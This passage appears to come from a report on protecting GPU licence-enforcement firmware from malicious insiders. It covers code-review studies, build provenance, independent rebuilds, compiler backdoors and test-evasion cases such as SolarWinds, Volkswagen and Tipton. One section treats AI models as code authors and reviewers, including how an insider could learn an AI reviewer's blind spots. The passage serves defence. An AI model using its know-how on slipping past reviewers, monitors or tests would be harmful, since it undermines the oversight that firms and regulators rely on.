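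They offer three explanations. People who review a great deal may grow tired and careless, they may have less time for each change, or security may require a skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The data don't show which of these apply. Busy senior reviewers may also receive the most difficult changes, though the model did account for some signs of difficulty, such as file complexity.

Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect when they had often reviewed the file before and when the review took longer. They were less likely to catch one when the change spanned more directories, and the number of directories was the strongest predictor in the model. When the author had labelled the change a bug fix, the odds of catching a defect were about 4.5 times as high, perhaps because reviewers are more careful when they know something has already gone wrong.

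The number of reviewers had no detectable effect, so the result does not support the idea that a company can make review reliable by adding reviewers. Extra reviewers may still help, because a project may send its riskiest changes to more people, which could hide the benefit.

For governance firmware, these results favour small changes, a limit on weekly reviews per person, and owners who know the file well. Pairs of developers who had often reviewed each other's work also caught more defects, and Paul and colleagues recommend encouraging such relationships because colleagues learn each other's weaknesses. But if one of the pair is a malicious insider, that familiarity could make the other too trusting. Collin and Jia Tan had reviewed each other's work for two years. Pairing an owner who knows the author with an assigned reviewer who doesn't would keep some of the benefit and reduce the risk.

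### What happens when reviewers look for security

Part of the problem is that reviewers are often not thinking about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review.

*Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined 432,585 review comments made between January 2017 and June 2022 on four projects from OpenStack, which provides software for running cloud services, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. It identified 614 comments that pointed out a security defect, or about one in 700. The comments were found by keyword search, which will have overlooked some. The share of defects that reviewers missed can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many defects there were. When reviewers raised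 a defect, more than half proposed a specific fix, and the developers usually made it. Defects were left unfixed mainly because the developer disagreed or someone thought they weren't worth fixing yet. An insider could easily give either reason, so an owner should decide when an objection is settled.

Two experiments tested whether a warning helps reviewers find flaws. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people, most of them working developers, reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. About half the versions contained SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which text typed by a user goes straight into a database command and can rewrite it. The others accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. Both flaws were visible in the changed lines.

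Of the 80 people who received the textbook flaw, an SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Of the 66 who received the unchecked number, 14 (21%) did. The researchers then told those who had failed that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and asked them to look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 found the unchecked number. Even with this warning, 45 of the 66, over two thirds, never found the unchecked number. Petrie's licence check needs the kind of test that was missing from this code, because the chip has to reject a negative allowance.

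Some participants found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted and mistook it for the vulnerability. A statistical test showed no general link between finding the bug and missing the vulnerability, but a reviewer should keep reading after finding one problem.

In *Less is More* the following year, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave the warning at the start. Their 150 participants reviewed code with two flaws: it protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm attackers can break, and it wrote sensitive information into an error message.

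- Without any instruction about security, 7 of 33 reviewers (21%) found the weak algorithm and 1 (3%) found the leak.
- With a request to focus on security, 25 of 41 (61%) found the weak algorithm and 19 (46%) found the leak.

This is an eightfold increase in the odds of detection, the number of successes for each failure, although the paper's summary calls it an increase in probability. The probability roughly tripled for the weak algorithm and rose about fifteenfold for the leak, but the leak's baseline was a single success.

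Other groups also received a security checklist, either a long one based on a widely used guide or a short one tailored to the flaws in the code. Neither checklist worked significantly better than the simple request alone. The request takes almost no effort, so a chip maker could put it at the top of every review of governance firmware, preferably as the specific question "How could a chip compute without a valid licence after this change?"

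Three of the uninstructed participants said that finding the weak algorithm was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed a separate security assessment would follow. Developers at a chip maker could assume the same, since they know other people will examine the finished image and approve the signature. The logic goes unchecked if those people assume that the reviewers checked it.

Both experiments used volunteers who had no previous knowledge of the code and nothing at stake. More than two thirds of those who opened the 2022 experiment did not finish it. An owner reviewing her own firmware ought to do better. But firmware is harder to read than a short piece of web software such as a holiday planner, and the flaws in the experiments' code were well known.

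An older experiment had similar results. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) tested manual security reviews of web applications that contained SQL injection vulnerabilities. Braz and colleagues describe detection in that study as relatively low. In their later paper, they note that it also concluded that finding one flaw may take several reviewers, which makes the method expensive.

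These figures all date from 2011 to 2022 and describe people reviewing code written mostly or entirely by other people. They are better evidence of what human reviewers tend to overlook than of how a team with today's tools performs. A company can measure its own reviewers by adding known flaws to a sample of proposed changes and counting how many they catch, with management's approval and a safeguard that keeps the flaws out of any build. The sample should include changes that remove checks, since those flaws matter most in governance firmware.

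### Why deliberate flaws are probably harder to catch

The studies above measure how well reviewers find either mistakes or flaws that researchers chose because they resemble common mistakes. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) observes that research on review has often focused on known vulnerabilities and neglected the coding weaknesses that can lead to them. Flaws planted by insiders differ even more from what researchers have usually counted.

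Honest developers make mistakes of all kinds, many of which their colleagues recognise at once, but an insider can choose a kind that her team has overlooked before. She can also decide when to submit the change, how large to make it and what to call it, and the Chromium OS results suggest that some of these choices affect whether reviewers catch the flaw.

When a reviewer asks about an odd line, an honest author often discovers the mistake while trying to explain it. An insider who planted the flaw already has an explanation, so the average detection rate for honest mistakes probably overstates how often reviewers would catch her.

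A malicious change has to achieve something, so a reviewer who asks what the change makes possible may notice an effect that its description doesn't explain. According to early text from SLSA, two-person review caught most, but not all, of the flaws that researchers deliberately put into Linux kernel patches.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Another reviewer helps only if he sees what the first one missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that none of a firm's reviewers has the knowledge to recognise half of all malicious changes, and that each reviewer independently catches 60% of the rest.

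One reviewer then catches 60% of one half, or 30% of all malicious changes. A second reviewer gets a chance at the 40% of visible changes that the first one missed, and catches 60% of those. Together they catch 84% of the visible half, or 42% overall. In general, if v is the visible share, p is each reviewer's chance of catching a visible change and n is the number of reviewers:

- Share caught = v × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

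As n grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so the result approaches v. With these figures, no number of reviewers can catch more than half.

A company that doesn't know reviewers can't detect half of the malicious changes could badly overestimate its safety. It might measure one reviewer's success rate at 30%, assume that every reviewer has an independent 30% chance of catching each malicious change, and use that to calculate the effect of adding more reviewers.

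| Reviewers | Share actually caught | Share the company would expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 42% | 51% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 49.5% | 83.2% |

Suppose the second reviewer is instead a specialist who catches 60% of the changes that are invisible to everyone else and, for simplicity, none of the visible ones. He and one ordinary reviewer would together catch 60% of all malicious changes, more than any number of ordinary reviewers could. To review a licence check, a useful pair might be a firmware developer and someone who attacks licensing systems for a living.

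The advantage is even greater against an insider who knows the team. The 42% is an average over both halves, but she can submit a change that is invisible to ordinary reviewers every time, and two of them would then catch nothing. With the specialist present, she faces a 60% chance of discovery whichever kind she picks.

A second reviewer can even make matters worse. Suppose two reviewers rely on each other and pay less attention, so that each catches only 30% of the visible changes. Together they catch 51% of the visible half, or 25.5% of all changes, whereas one careful reviewer would have caught 30% of all changes. To discourage this, the company can ask each reviewer to answer a different question in writing, such as what the code now permits or what the tests no longer cover.

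### Accomplices and the choice of reviewer

An insider who cannot deceive her reviewers might recruit one. Suppose Dana has one accomplice among ten qualified colleagues. If the rules require only one reviewer and let her choose, she picks the accomplice every time, and no honest person reads her change. If the system picks the reviewer at random, the chance that it picks her accomplice is one in ten.

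Assigning reviewers at random protects little if an insider can withdraw her change and resubmit it to get another draw. If each draw has a one-in-ten chance of picking her accomplice, ten draws give her about a 65% chance of getting the accomplice at least once. The system should therefore keep the same reviewer when a change returns in a similar form. It should also record every reassignment, including those that managers request because someone is on holiday.

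If every change needs both an owner and an assigned reviewer, who must be different people, an insider with one accomplice still has to get the change past at least one honest colleague. SLSA describes an easier way around such rules, in which one person controls two accounts and uses one to approve changes submitted from the other. To prevent this, the company has to tie each account that can approve changes to one known employee.

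Firmware teams are often small, and only three or four people may understand a licence check. Choosing a reviewer at random from so few people is still fairly predictable, and they probably know each other well. A reviewer from another department or a contracted outside firm will know less about the code but is harder to recruit secretly. An insider doesn't need an accomplice, though, if she can write a flaw that her colleagues never notice.

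### AI-written changes and AI reviewers

Developers increasingly let AI models write code, and many teams have a model comment on a change before a person reads it. Both practices affect how effective two-party review is.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI model cannot be either of the two people who approve a change. AI-written code can still pass with little human attention. A developer who has a model write a change and uploads it herself counts as one of the two, even if she has hardly read it, so the change needs only one colleague's approval. For governance firmware, it would be safer to require two human reviewers besides the person who instructed the model.

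That person should also count as the author and be fully responsible for the change. Otherwise an insider could ask the model for a subtle weakness and blame the model if someone found it. Keeping the instructions given to the model with the change would give investigators something to check, although an insider could have worked out the flaw elsewhere first.

AI authors also increase the amount of code that people have to review. This could lead reviewers to miss more defects, since the busiest reviewers in the Chromium OS study were the least likely to catch one. A chip maker can reduce this risk by restricting how much AI-written code enters the governance part of the firmware, which can be small and need not change often.

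An AI model can check every change for security problems without getting bored, and it can read the unchanged files around a change, where Dana's missing call would be. Its usefulness depends on how often it raises false alarms as well as how often it catches malicious changes. Suppose one change in 1,000 is malicious, and a model always catches it but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. For every 1,000 changes, the team receives about 51 warnings, of which one is real. After forty false warnings in a row, reviewers may well dismiss the next one. A chip maker should measure the model's detection and false alarm rates on its own firmware, using the same planted flaws it tests people with, before relying on the model's verdict.

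Running the same model twice does not provide two independent reviewers, because both runs come from the same training and will tend to share blind spots. The runs may differ by chance, so the second sometimes catches what the first overlooked, as the second ordinary reviewer did in the example above, but the ceiling on what the model can catch stays the same. An insider may also have access to the model at work and could then learn from its responses what it misses, whereas she cannot rehearse a review with a human colleague without arousing suspicion.

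A model from a different developer is likely to add more, though it may have been trained on much of the same public code. Even models from one developer can differ in what they detect, as GPT5 and GPT5 mini did on the xz library, but one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

Whoever writes an AI reviewer's instructions can also influence what it flags. SLSA advises companies to keep track of anyone who can both approve changes and control an automated account, because that person could supply two approvals on their own. The simplest rule is to let an AI reviewer block a change or request another human reviewer, but never to count its approval towards the number required.

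## Checking that the build matches the reviewed source

A dishonest build engineer can add something during the build that appears nowhere in the source, so even a perfect source review won't catch it. A company can check the engineer's work in two main ways. It can have the build system keep a signed record of each build, or have other people repeat the build elsewhere and compare the results. The record is only as trustworthy as the people who run the build system. Repeating the build takes more work, but it doesn't depend on the build engineer's honesty.

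### Clean source and a genuine signature at SolarWinds

In 2020 SolarWinds, which sells network management software, released updates to its Orion product that contained a backdoor, now known as SUNBURST. After about five months of investigation, SolarWinds reported that the attackers had changed only the builds, not its source repository.

CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds investigate the attack, describes the attackers' tool in *SUNSPOT*. During an Orion build, the tool replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, then restored the original. A developer who looked at the file before or after the build would have seen the original code. The attackers also took care that the swap would not break the build, because a failure would have led developers to look for the cause.

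SolarWinds then signed the backdoored software. Microsoft concluded that the attackers probably inserted their code before the final stages of the build, which include signing. According to an analysis on Google Cloud's site, several backdoored updates were signed and posted to SolarWinds' own update site from March to May 2020. Microsoft put the backdoor at almost 4,000 lines. A change that large would have stood out in source review, but no reviewer ever received it.

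SolarWinds reported that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version and estimated that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. The company has an interest in a low figure, though it says US government estimates are consistent with its own.

The attackers were outsiders, and SolarWinds believes they worked for a foreign state. They had been inside its systems for at least nine months before they tested their method in October 2019. A build engineer would have had that access from the first day and could have explained away anything odd on the servers.

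According to Microsoft, the October trial added only empty pieces of code. Even so, anyone who had rebuilt Orion from its source on a clean machine could have noticed, five months before the first backdoored release, that their file differed from the shipped one. This assumes that the Orion build normally produced identical files each time, which few commercial builds did.

### What build provenance records

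Build provenance is a signed record of which source and which build system produced a file. For version 8 of a GPU's firmware, it would contain the hash of the release image, the repository and exact revision of the source, the identity of the build system and the settings for the build. Before the image goes to the signers, a program can check the record in three steps:

1. The signature on the record comes from a build system that the company trusts.
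2. The hash in the record is the hash of this image.
3. The repository, revision and settings are the expected ones, and there are no settings the program doesn't recognise.

The third step requires a list of expected values. Anyone who can edit that list can make a wrong build pass the check, so SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* recommends that two people approve changes to it.

SLSA grades builds separately from source code. A company can meet the highest source level, with two people agreeing to every change, and still have a build system that meets none of the three build levels.

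| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build took place, with or without a signature | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong revision |
| 2 | A hosted build system, not someone's own workstation, that creates and signs the record | Changes to the file after the build |
| 3 | Isolation of each build from other builds and from the key that signs the records | Changes during the build by people who use the system |

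A SLSA Level 1 record is trivial to forge. Forging a Level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one. According to SLSA, this should deter employees who could lose their jobs over it. Forging a Level 3 record would require exploiting a weakness in the build system, which is beyond most attackers.

SLSA lists protection against insiders among the benefits of Level 3, but also states that the level "does not cover compromise of the build platform itself", for instance by a malicious insider. The two statements are compatible because they concern different insiders. Dana, the developer who moved a licence check, only uses the build system, and at Level 3 she cannot reach the signing key or interfere with a colleague's build. The build engineer administers the system, and SLSA describes such an administrator as able to run any code on it, read its secret keys and log in to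 a build in progress. He could alter the firmware and still have the system issue a flawless record.

SLSA suggests guarding against abuse by administrators by requiring two people to approve privileged actions and keeping an audit log. In one of its examples, an attacker changes a build using the access that lets on-call engineers log in to build machines and fix faults. An auditor should therefore ask who can log in to a machine while it builds a release, who must approve the login, and who reads the log afterwards. The log needs to be stored where the build engineers cannot edit it.

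A chip maker could also rent its build system from an outside provider. Its own build engineer would then have no more power over the system than Dana, but the chip maker would have to trust the provider's administrators instead. Many chip makers would also hesitate to put their source code on someone else's machines.

Level 3 has two further gaps that matter for firmware. SLSA requires only a best effort to record the compilers, libraries and supplier files that went into the image, so the list may be incomplete. Part of the build may also run on a machine outside the build system. Early drafts of SLSA had a fourth level with a complete list of inputs, no undeclared inputs and reproducible builds. Version 1.2 mentions these only as possible future requirements, so a chip maker that wants them has to impose them itself.

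### TanStack and Red Hat: valid provenance on malicious packages

TanStack publishes free JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. This took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware then spread itself to other projects. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, had documented 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages.

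All 84 TanStack versions had cryptographically valid provenance records. The records were also accurate, because the attackers had run their code inside the project's real release build. Each record listed the correct repository, release procedure and build system, so a customer who compared these details with the expected values would have accepted the packages.

Unit 42 called this the first documented case of self-spreading malware on npm with valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project agrees that the signatures were valid but disputes the level, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that the build system did not meet Level 3's isolation requirements. Contrary to those requirements, one build could leave behind files that a later build would use, and code running inside a build could access the credential that authorised the signature.

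A customer can't tell from a valid signature whether the build system isolates its builds. Someone has to examine the system itself, and SLSA recommends repeating such assessments. If a chip maker claims SLSA Level 3, an auditor should ask who made the assessment and when.

Both builds that produced the malicious TanStack packages failed their tests, and the normal publishing step never ran. According to SLSA, an alert on packages from failed builds would have exposed the attack within minutes. A chip maker can go further and block any image from a failed build before it reaches the signers.

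In the second case, on 1 June, attackers published malicious versions of at least 32 packages belonging to Red Hat, a large maker of Linux software. These also had valid provenance. According to Unit 42, the attackers used an employee's compromised GitHub account to add changes that bypassed code review. Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* reported that nobody yet knew how they had got into the account. The packages were parts of the web interface for one of Red Hat's cloud products. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) states that the company released no version of that product while the malicious packages were available.

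Both attacks began with outsiders, so neither shows how often insiders succeed. But the owner of the account could have done everything the Red Hat attackers did.

The two cases call for different checks. At Red Hat, the build system accurately recorded a build from source that nobody had reviewed. The malicious changes were not part of the project's normal history, so a rule that releases must come from the reviewed main branch would probably have rejected them. That rule would not have helped TanStack, where the recorded source was correct and the corruption happened inside the build. SLSA points out that people who rebuilt the packages on their own machines would not have used the corrupted files, so their result would have differed from the malicious one.

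### How to carry out an independent rebuild

A reproducible build gives a bit-for-bit identical file whenever the same source and tools are used. This adds security only once someone else repeats the build and compares the files, which is called an independent rebuild. For governance firmware, an independent rebuild could work as follows.

1. **Fix the inputs.** The company writes down the exact source revision, the hash of every compiler, library and supplier's file, and all the build settings. Two people approve the list.
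2. **Separate the sites.** A second team builds on machines that the main build engineer cannot access. It has its own administrators and passwords and shares no storage with the main site.
3. **Fetch the inputs separately.** The second team takes the source directly from the reviewed repository and the tools from their suppliers. It accepts nothing from the main build site.
4. **Build offline.** Neither build can download anything that is missing from the list.
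5. **Record the hashes.** Each team submits its hash before it sees the other's, so neither can simply copy the expected answer.
6. **Compare.** If the hashes match, the image can go on to the next check. If they differ, the release stops.
7. **Investigate a mismatch.** People from outside both teams look for the cause. When they have found and fixed it, both teams build again from the beginning.

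Suppose the chip maker does this for two releases, with these invented and shortened hashes:

| Firmware | Main build | Independent rebuild | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 8 | 7c1e…d094 | 7c1e…d094 | Match |
| Version 9 | e35b…6a10 | 02f8…c97d | Mismatch |

For version 8, the match means that both sites built identical files. A build engineer at the main site could not have altered that site's file unless someone or something made the same change at the other site.

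The hashes for version 9 show that the files differ but not where, so the investigators compare the two images byte by byte. They find differences in two places. Four bytes in the header hold the build time, which is harmless. Another sixty are in the code that counts down the licence meter. There, the main build has an instruction that skips the countdown, and nothing in the source corresponds to it.

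The company doesn't yet know whether the build engineer did this, an outsider took over his account, or someone tampered with the compiler at the main site. A third build on fresh machines matches the rebuild except for the timestamp, which suggests that the problem arose at the main site. The company withholds version 9 and preserves the main build machines as evidence.

The build time was a real cause of the mismatch, but the investigators would have missed the sabotage if they had stopped there. A company that sees harmless mismatches in every release will get used to explaining them, so it should remove the harmless causes until any mismatch is a reason to investigate.

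### What makes a rebuild independent

A dishonest image passes the comparison only if both sites produce the same dishonest image. That can happen because an attacker controls both sites, or because both use something he has subverted, such as a compiler. Let p be the chance that he controls any one site, c the chance that he has subverted something all of them share, and n the number of sites. If control of one site doesn't make control of another more likely, then:

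- Chance that a dishonest image passes = c + (1 − c) × p^n

With invented values of 1% for p and 0.5% for c, the chance is about 1.5% with one site, 0.51% with two and 0.50% with three. The second site removes about two thirds of the risk, but the third adds almost nothing, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared compiler. With two sites and no shared weakness, the chance would be 0.01%.

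SLSA makes the same point with the example of rebuilders that all run the same build software. If that software has a flaw that a build request can trigger, an attacker can compromise them all.

Build environments can also share a weakness through the people who run them. After the attack, SolarWinds began building in three environments with separate credentials and comparing the results, so that an attacker would have to succeed in all three. SolarWinds later described the environments as having different roles. The standard environment builds the software, a validation environment with no internet connection receives all the same build jobs, and a security environment scans the product before release. Only a limited group of operations staff can use the validation environment. This restriction helps against outsiders, but it would stop an insider only if nobody in that group could also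 alter the standard build. An auditor should compare the administrators of the standard and validation environments name by name.

SLSA expresses doubt that closed source companies will do any of this. They would have to show their source to outsiders, which it calls unacceptable in many cases, or run several independent build systems of their own, which it says would probably cost too much. However, SolarWinds evidently found its version affordable, and a chip maker would need to rebuild only its firmware, which is small compared with most commercial software.

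In-house rebuilds cannot help if management orders the subversion, so at least one rebuilder of governance firmware should answer to someone outside the chip maker, such as the regulator. To protect the source code, that rebuilder could bring its own machines to a closed room at the chip maker and leave with only the hash of the image it built. It could then publish the hash, ideally in a transparency log, so that customers can check that they received the same image.

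An outside rebuild would also improve the firmware check in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. That service compares measurements of the GPU with reference values from Nvidia's own build process, so firmware from a subverted build would pass the check. Taking the reference values from a rebuild at a separate site would let the service detect the mismatch.

### Obstacles in firmware

Most differences between untampered builds come from details that the build copies into the file, such as the date, the name of the machine or the order in which it read the source files. Developers usually fix these by replacing the detail with a constant. Many open-source tools accept a fixed time from a standard setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which a project can set to the time of its last source change.

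Experience with Linux distributions suggests that such fixes can make most packages reproducible. Debian's test service builds each package twice, deliberately varying details such as the date, and for several years well over 90% of packages have built reproducibly. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt about 710,000 packages from 2017 to 2023 versions of Nixpkgs, the package collection of the Nix system, which fixes the inputs of each build precisely. The share that came out identical ranged from 69% to 91%, with an upward trend, and embedded dates caused about 15% of the failures.

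These rates are for open-source packages built with free compilers, so firmware may start out less reproducible. However, a chip maker needs to make only one image reproducible and can spend months on it. Three obstacles are more specific to firmware.

**Embedded signatures.** A firmware image often contains parts that are already signed. A rebuilder without the private key cannot recreate those signatures, and some signature methods use random numbers, so even the keyholder gets a different result each time. Teams usually compare the images without their signatures and check the signatures separately. The excluded bytes have to be exactly those of the signatures, in fixed positions, because the comparison would miss anything else in that space. If the company encrypts its firmware, the teams should compare the images before encryption, since a rebuilder may not be able to reproduce the encrypted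 bytes either.

**Proprietary compilers.** Firmware for unusual processors may need a compiler that only one supplier sells. The second team, which rebuilds the firmware to check it, needs a licence and the identical version, possibly years after the supplier has stopped offering it. If the compiler produces different output from the same source, only the supplier can fix it. The chip maker should make reproducible output a condition of purchase and archive a copy of each version it uses.

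**Vendor binaries.** Suppliers often deliver parts of the firmware, such as a memory controller's start-up code, as machine code without source. Both teams then copy the same file into their images, so the hashes match regardless of what the file contains. Checking the file's own hash shows whether anyone at the chip maker has altered it since delivery. It can't detect tampering by an insider at the supplier, so the supplier would need its own independent rebuild. Where that isn't possible, the chip maker should keep such files out of the processor that checks licences.

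A team that cannot yet reproduce the whole firmware image can start with the governance code. If the licence check and the meter are in a separate module, the team can reproduce that module exactly long before the rest. An exact match covers only that module, though, and other firmware with enough privileges could still interfere with it while the chip is running.

### When the compiler itself is dishonest

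A compiler is itself a program that has to be compiled. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson used this fact to show that clean source code does not guarantee a clean build. He described a compiler with two hidden functions. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a backdoor. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both hidden functions to the new version.

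After that, the attacker can delete every trace of the backdoor from the compiler's source. Reviewers will find nothing wrong in the source of the compiler or the password program, but recompiling them with the existing compiler will reproduce the backdoor. An independent rebuild will not detect it if both sites use the same compromised compiler, because they will produce the same compromised file.

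The security writer Schneier, in *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion*, noted that the attack reminded many people of Thompson's lecture. The attackers only had to change the source code given to an uncompromised compiler, whereas Thompson's attack subverted the compiler itself. A build at a second site would have exposed the change.

David A. Wheeler published an answer to Thompson in 2005 and developed it in a doctoral thesis in 2009. He called it diverse double-compiling. Suppose a company has a compiler A that it wants to check, A's source code S, and an unrelated compiler T that can also compile S. Write C(X, S) for the file that compiler X makes from S. The company first confirms that C(A, S) = A, so that A reproduces itself exactly. Then it does the following:

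1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler: A1 = C(T, S)
2. Compile S again with that new compiler: A2 = C(A1, S)
3. Compare A2 with A

A1 will not be identical to A, because T generates different machine code. But if T compiled the source S correctly, A1 behaves as S specifies, just as an uncompromised A would. Two compilers that behave the same way produce the same file from the same source, so A2 should be bit-for-bit identical to A. If A contains hidden functions that are not in S, A2 will lack them and the two files will not match.

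For example, suppose the suspect compiler, A, adds a thousand bytes of hidden code whenever it compiles itself. A second compiler, T, does not add this code, so compiling A's source with T produces a clean version, A1. Compiling the same source with A1 produces A2, which lacks the thousand bytes and therefore differs from A. Wheeler carried out this procedure on real compilers, including the widely used GCC.

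The method rests on several assumptions:

- T does not contain the same hidden functions, or others that affect how it compiles S. It may have unrelated faults.
- S is the complete source of A, including any libraries that become part of it.
- The compilation is reproducible. Otherwise an honest compiler could fail the comparison.
- The machines and other programs that carry out the steps do not tamper with the files.

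T can be slow, old or written for another kind of processor, which makes it easier to find one that the attacker is unlikely to have tampered with. To defeat the check, he would have to subvert A and T in compatible ways before he knew which T the company would choose.

A match proves that A corresponds to S, the compiler's source. If S contained malicious code, A2 would contain it too, so somebody still has to read S.

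The main practical difficulty for a chip maker is obtaining S. A supplier of a proprietary compiler will rarely hand over its source, and without it only the supplier, or an auditor the supplier allows to see the source, can carry out the procedure. This is a good reason to run the governance part of the firmware on a processor that an open-source compiler supports.

Replacing the compiler on his own build machines is easier for a build engineer than Thompson's attack. To catch this, the company needs only two teams that obtain the compiler separately and compare its hash before each build. Diverse double-compiling is for the rarer case in which the compiler was already compromised when it left the supplier. A company with a limited budget should set up the second build site before it adopts diverse double-compiling.

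### Malice that both builds reproduce

Suppose Dana's reviewers miss the removed licence check and accept her change. Both teams fetch the approved revision, use uncompromised compilers and obtain the same hash. The build record is accurate and would satisfy Level 3, but every chip that installs the image will still have the flaw.

Comparing two rebuilds also can't reveal anything else malicious in the approved inputs. A malicious build script in the repository or a malicious setting on the approved list would affect both builds. Both teams also need to start from the repository, because two rebuilds from the xz release archive would have produced the same backdoored library.

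A rebuild can make the image at most as trustworthy as the source. In the invented example in which two reviewers caught 42% of malicious source changes, a perfect rebuild of every release would not raise that figure.

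## Examining the finished firmware before approval

An independent rebuild can't detect malicious code that reviewers accepted or that a supplier delivered without source. Before anyone signs the release image, the company can compare it with the previous version, test whether it enforces its rules, feed it unusual inputs, and prove statements about its most important parts. These methods find different kinds of malicious code, but most can't easily detect code that behaves properly until a condition arises that the examiners didn't think to create.

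### Tracing every difference to an approved change

Version 8 of a GPU's firmware will mostly be the same as version 7, so analysts can concentrate on what has changed. The release should go ahead only if they can trace every difference to a change that reviewers approved.

1. Unpack both images into their parts: header, code, data, built-in keys and suppliers' files.
2. Compare the parts, taking the code one function (a self-contained block of a program) at a time.
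3. Write next to each difference the approved change that accounts for it.
4. If any difference remains unexplained, stop the release and give it to someone outside the build team.

An invented comparison might look like this:

| Difference between versions 7 and 8 | Approved change | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Version number in the header | Release request | Accept |
| Comparison of licence numbers moved to a new function | Dana's tidy-up | Accept |
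| Memory controller's start-up code | Supplier's update, with the hash the supplier gave | Accept, contents unknown |
| Regulator's public key | None | Stop |

The finding in the last row may well have prevented a disaster, because whoever holds the matching private key could write licences for any chip. But the analysts accepted Dana's change, which lets a data centre renew its chips with a used licence, because they could trace it to code that reviewers had approved. The check only looks for code that nobody approved, so it can't find code that somebody approved by mistake.

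Comparing two versions byte by byte produces too many differences to be useful. One added line of code can shift everything after it, and a new compiler can alter nearly every function. To separate the compiler's changes from changes in the source, analysts can rebuild version 7's source with the new compiler and compare the result with version 8.

Tools that match functions between versions also require some manual work when firmware runs without an operating system. *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff* (2026) compared versions of heavy-vehicle firmware. A critical step was manually matching the interrupt handlers, the routines a processor runs when hardware signals an event. The comparison revealed unannounced security fixes, so outsiders can find undocumented changes without the source code. A chip maker's own analysts have an easier job because they have the source code and function names.

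Comparing versions also works only if version 7 was not subverted. A company that is just starting to do this needs to examine one version completely before it can rely on comparisons.

### Testing each rule

Behavioural tests run the firmware on a real chip and check what it does. For a licence check like Petrie's, testers should at least try:

- a licence for a different chip
- a used licence, both at start-up and at renewal
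- a negative allowance and an absurdly large one
- a licence with a damaged signature, and one signed with the wrong key
- restarting the chip after its meter has reached zero
- a valid licence, which the chip must accept

The used licence would expose Dana's change at renewal. The valid licence matters because an insider might want to halt paying customers' chips.

Testers should check that a chip has stopped computing by measuring the work it completes or the power it draws, because a subverted meter could report zero while the chip kept computing. They should also run a few chips to the end of a full-length licence, which lasts almost eight days in Petrie's example, in case the firmware treats long licences differently from the small allowances that are quicker to test.

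Tests can only sample what the firmware might do. Suppose malicious code runs only when a licence contains one particular 64-bit value. There are 2^64 possible values, about 18 billion billion. A tester who tried a billion random values every second for a year would have about a 0.2% chance of finding it.

### How Tipton and Volkswagen passed official tests

Eddie Tipton, the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, wrote software that drew winning lottery numbers. His code made the numbers predictable on a few dates each year, and he and his associates won prizes in several states from 2005 to 2011. Gaming Laboratories International, an independent testing company, had certified the software.

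On every other day the numbers were properly random, so statistical tests of ordinary draws would have found nothing wrong. He was caught because his associates tried to collect a $16.5 million jackpot without revealing who had bought the ticket. In 2014 investigators released a video of the purchase, and people recognised him. Investigators found the code only later, on a machine from Wisconsin's lottery.

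According to an early account of the investigation, someone added the code after the laboratory's audit. If so, the certificate applied to a different file, and comparing the running software's hash with the certified version's would have exposed the swap. According to later accounts, the code was already there during the audit and the laboratory missed it. A chip maker needs to guard against both possibilities by examining the exact image it will sign.

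Choosing test dates at random is a poor defence against a trick like Tipton's. If code misbehaves on three days a year, ten random test days have an 8% chance of including one of them. Setting the chip's clock to every date in the next ten years takes about 3,650 runs, which a machine can do unattended. It may be faster to read the code and look for any part that uses the date. Governance code in Petrie's design has no obvious need to do so, because his licences count clock cycles and contain no date.

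Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected the official laboratory test and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, the software let the cars emit far more nitrogen oxides. The cars passed for years because the test followed a published driving pattern that the software could recognise.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, and one emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and carried out a recall, which did not fix them. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after US regulators threatened not to approve its new models. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

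The equivalent of a road test for governance firmware is to run chips from ordinary stock the way a customer would. Examiners should choose some of the tests at the last minute and not tell the developers what they are. The signed image should not contain a special test mode, and developers should have a strong justification for any code that checks for test equipment. If field measurements contradict laboratory results, someone other than the developers should investigate, because Volkswagen delayed the exposure of its cheating by more than a year by explaining such a discrepancy itself.

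### Fuzzing

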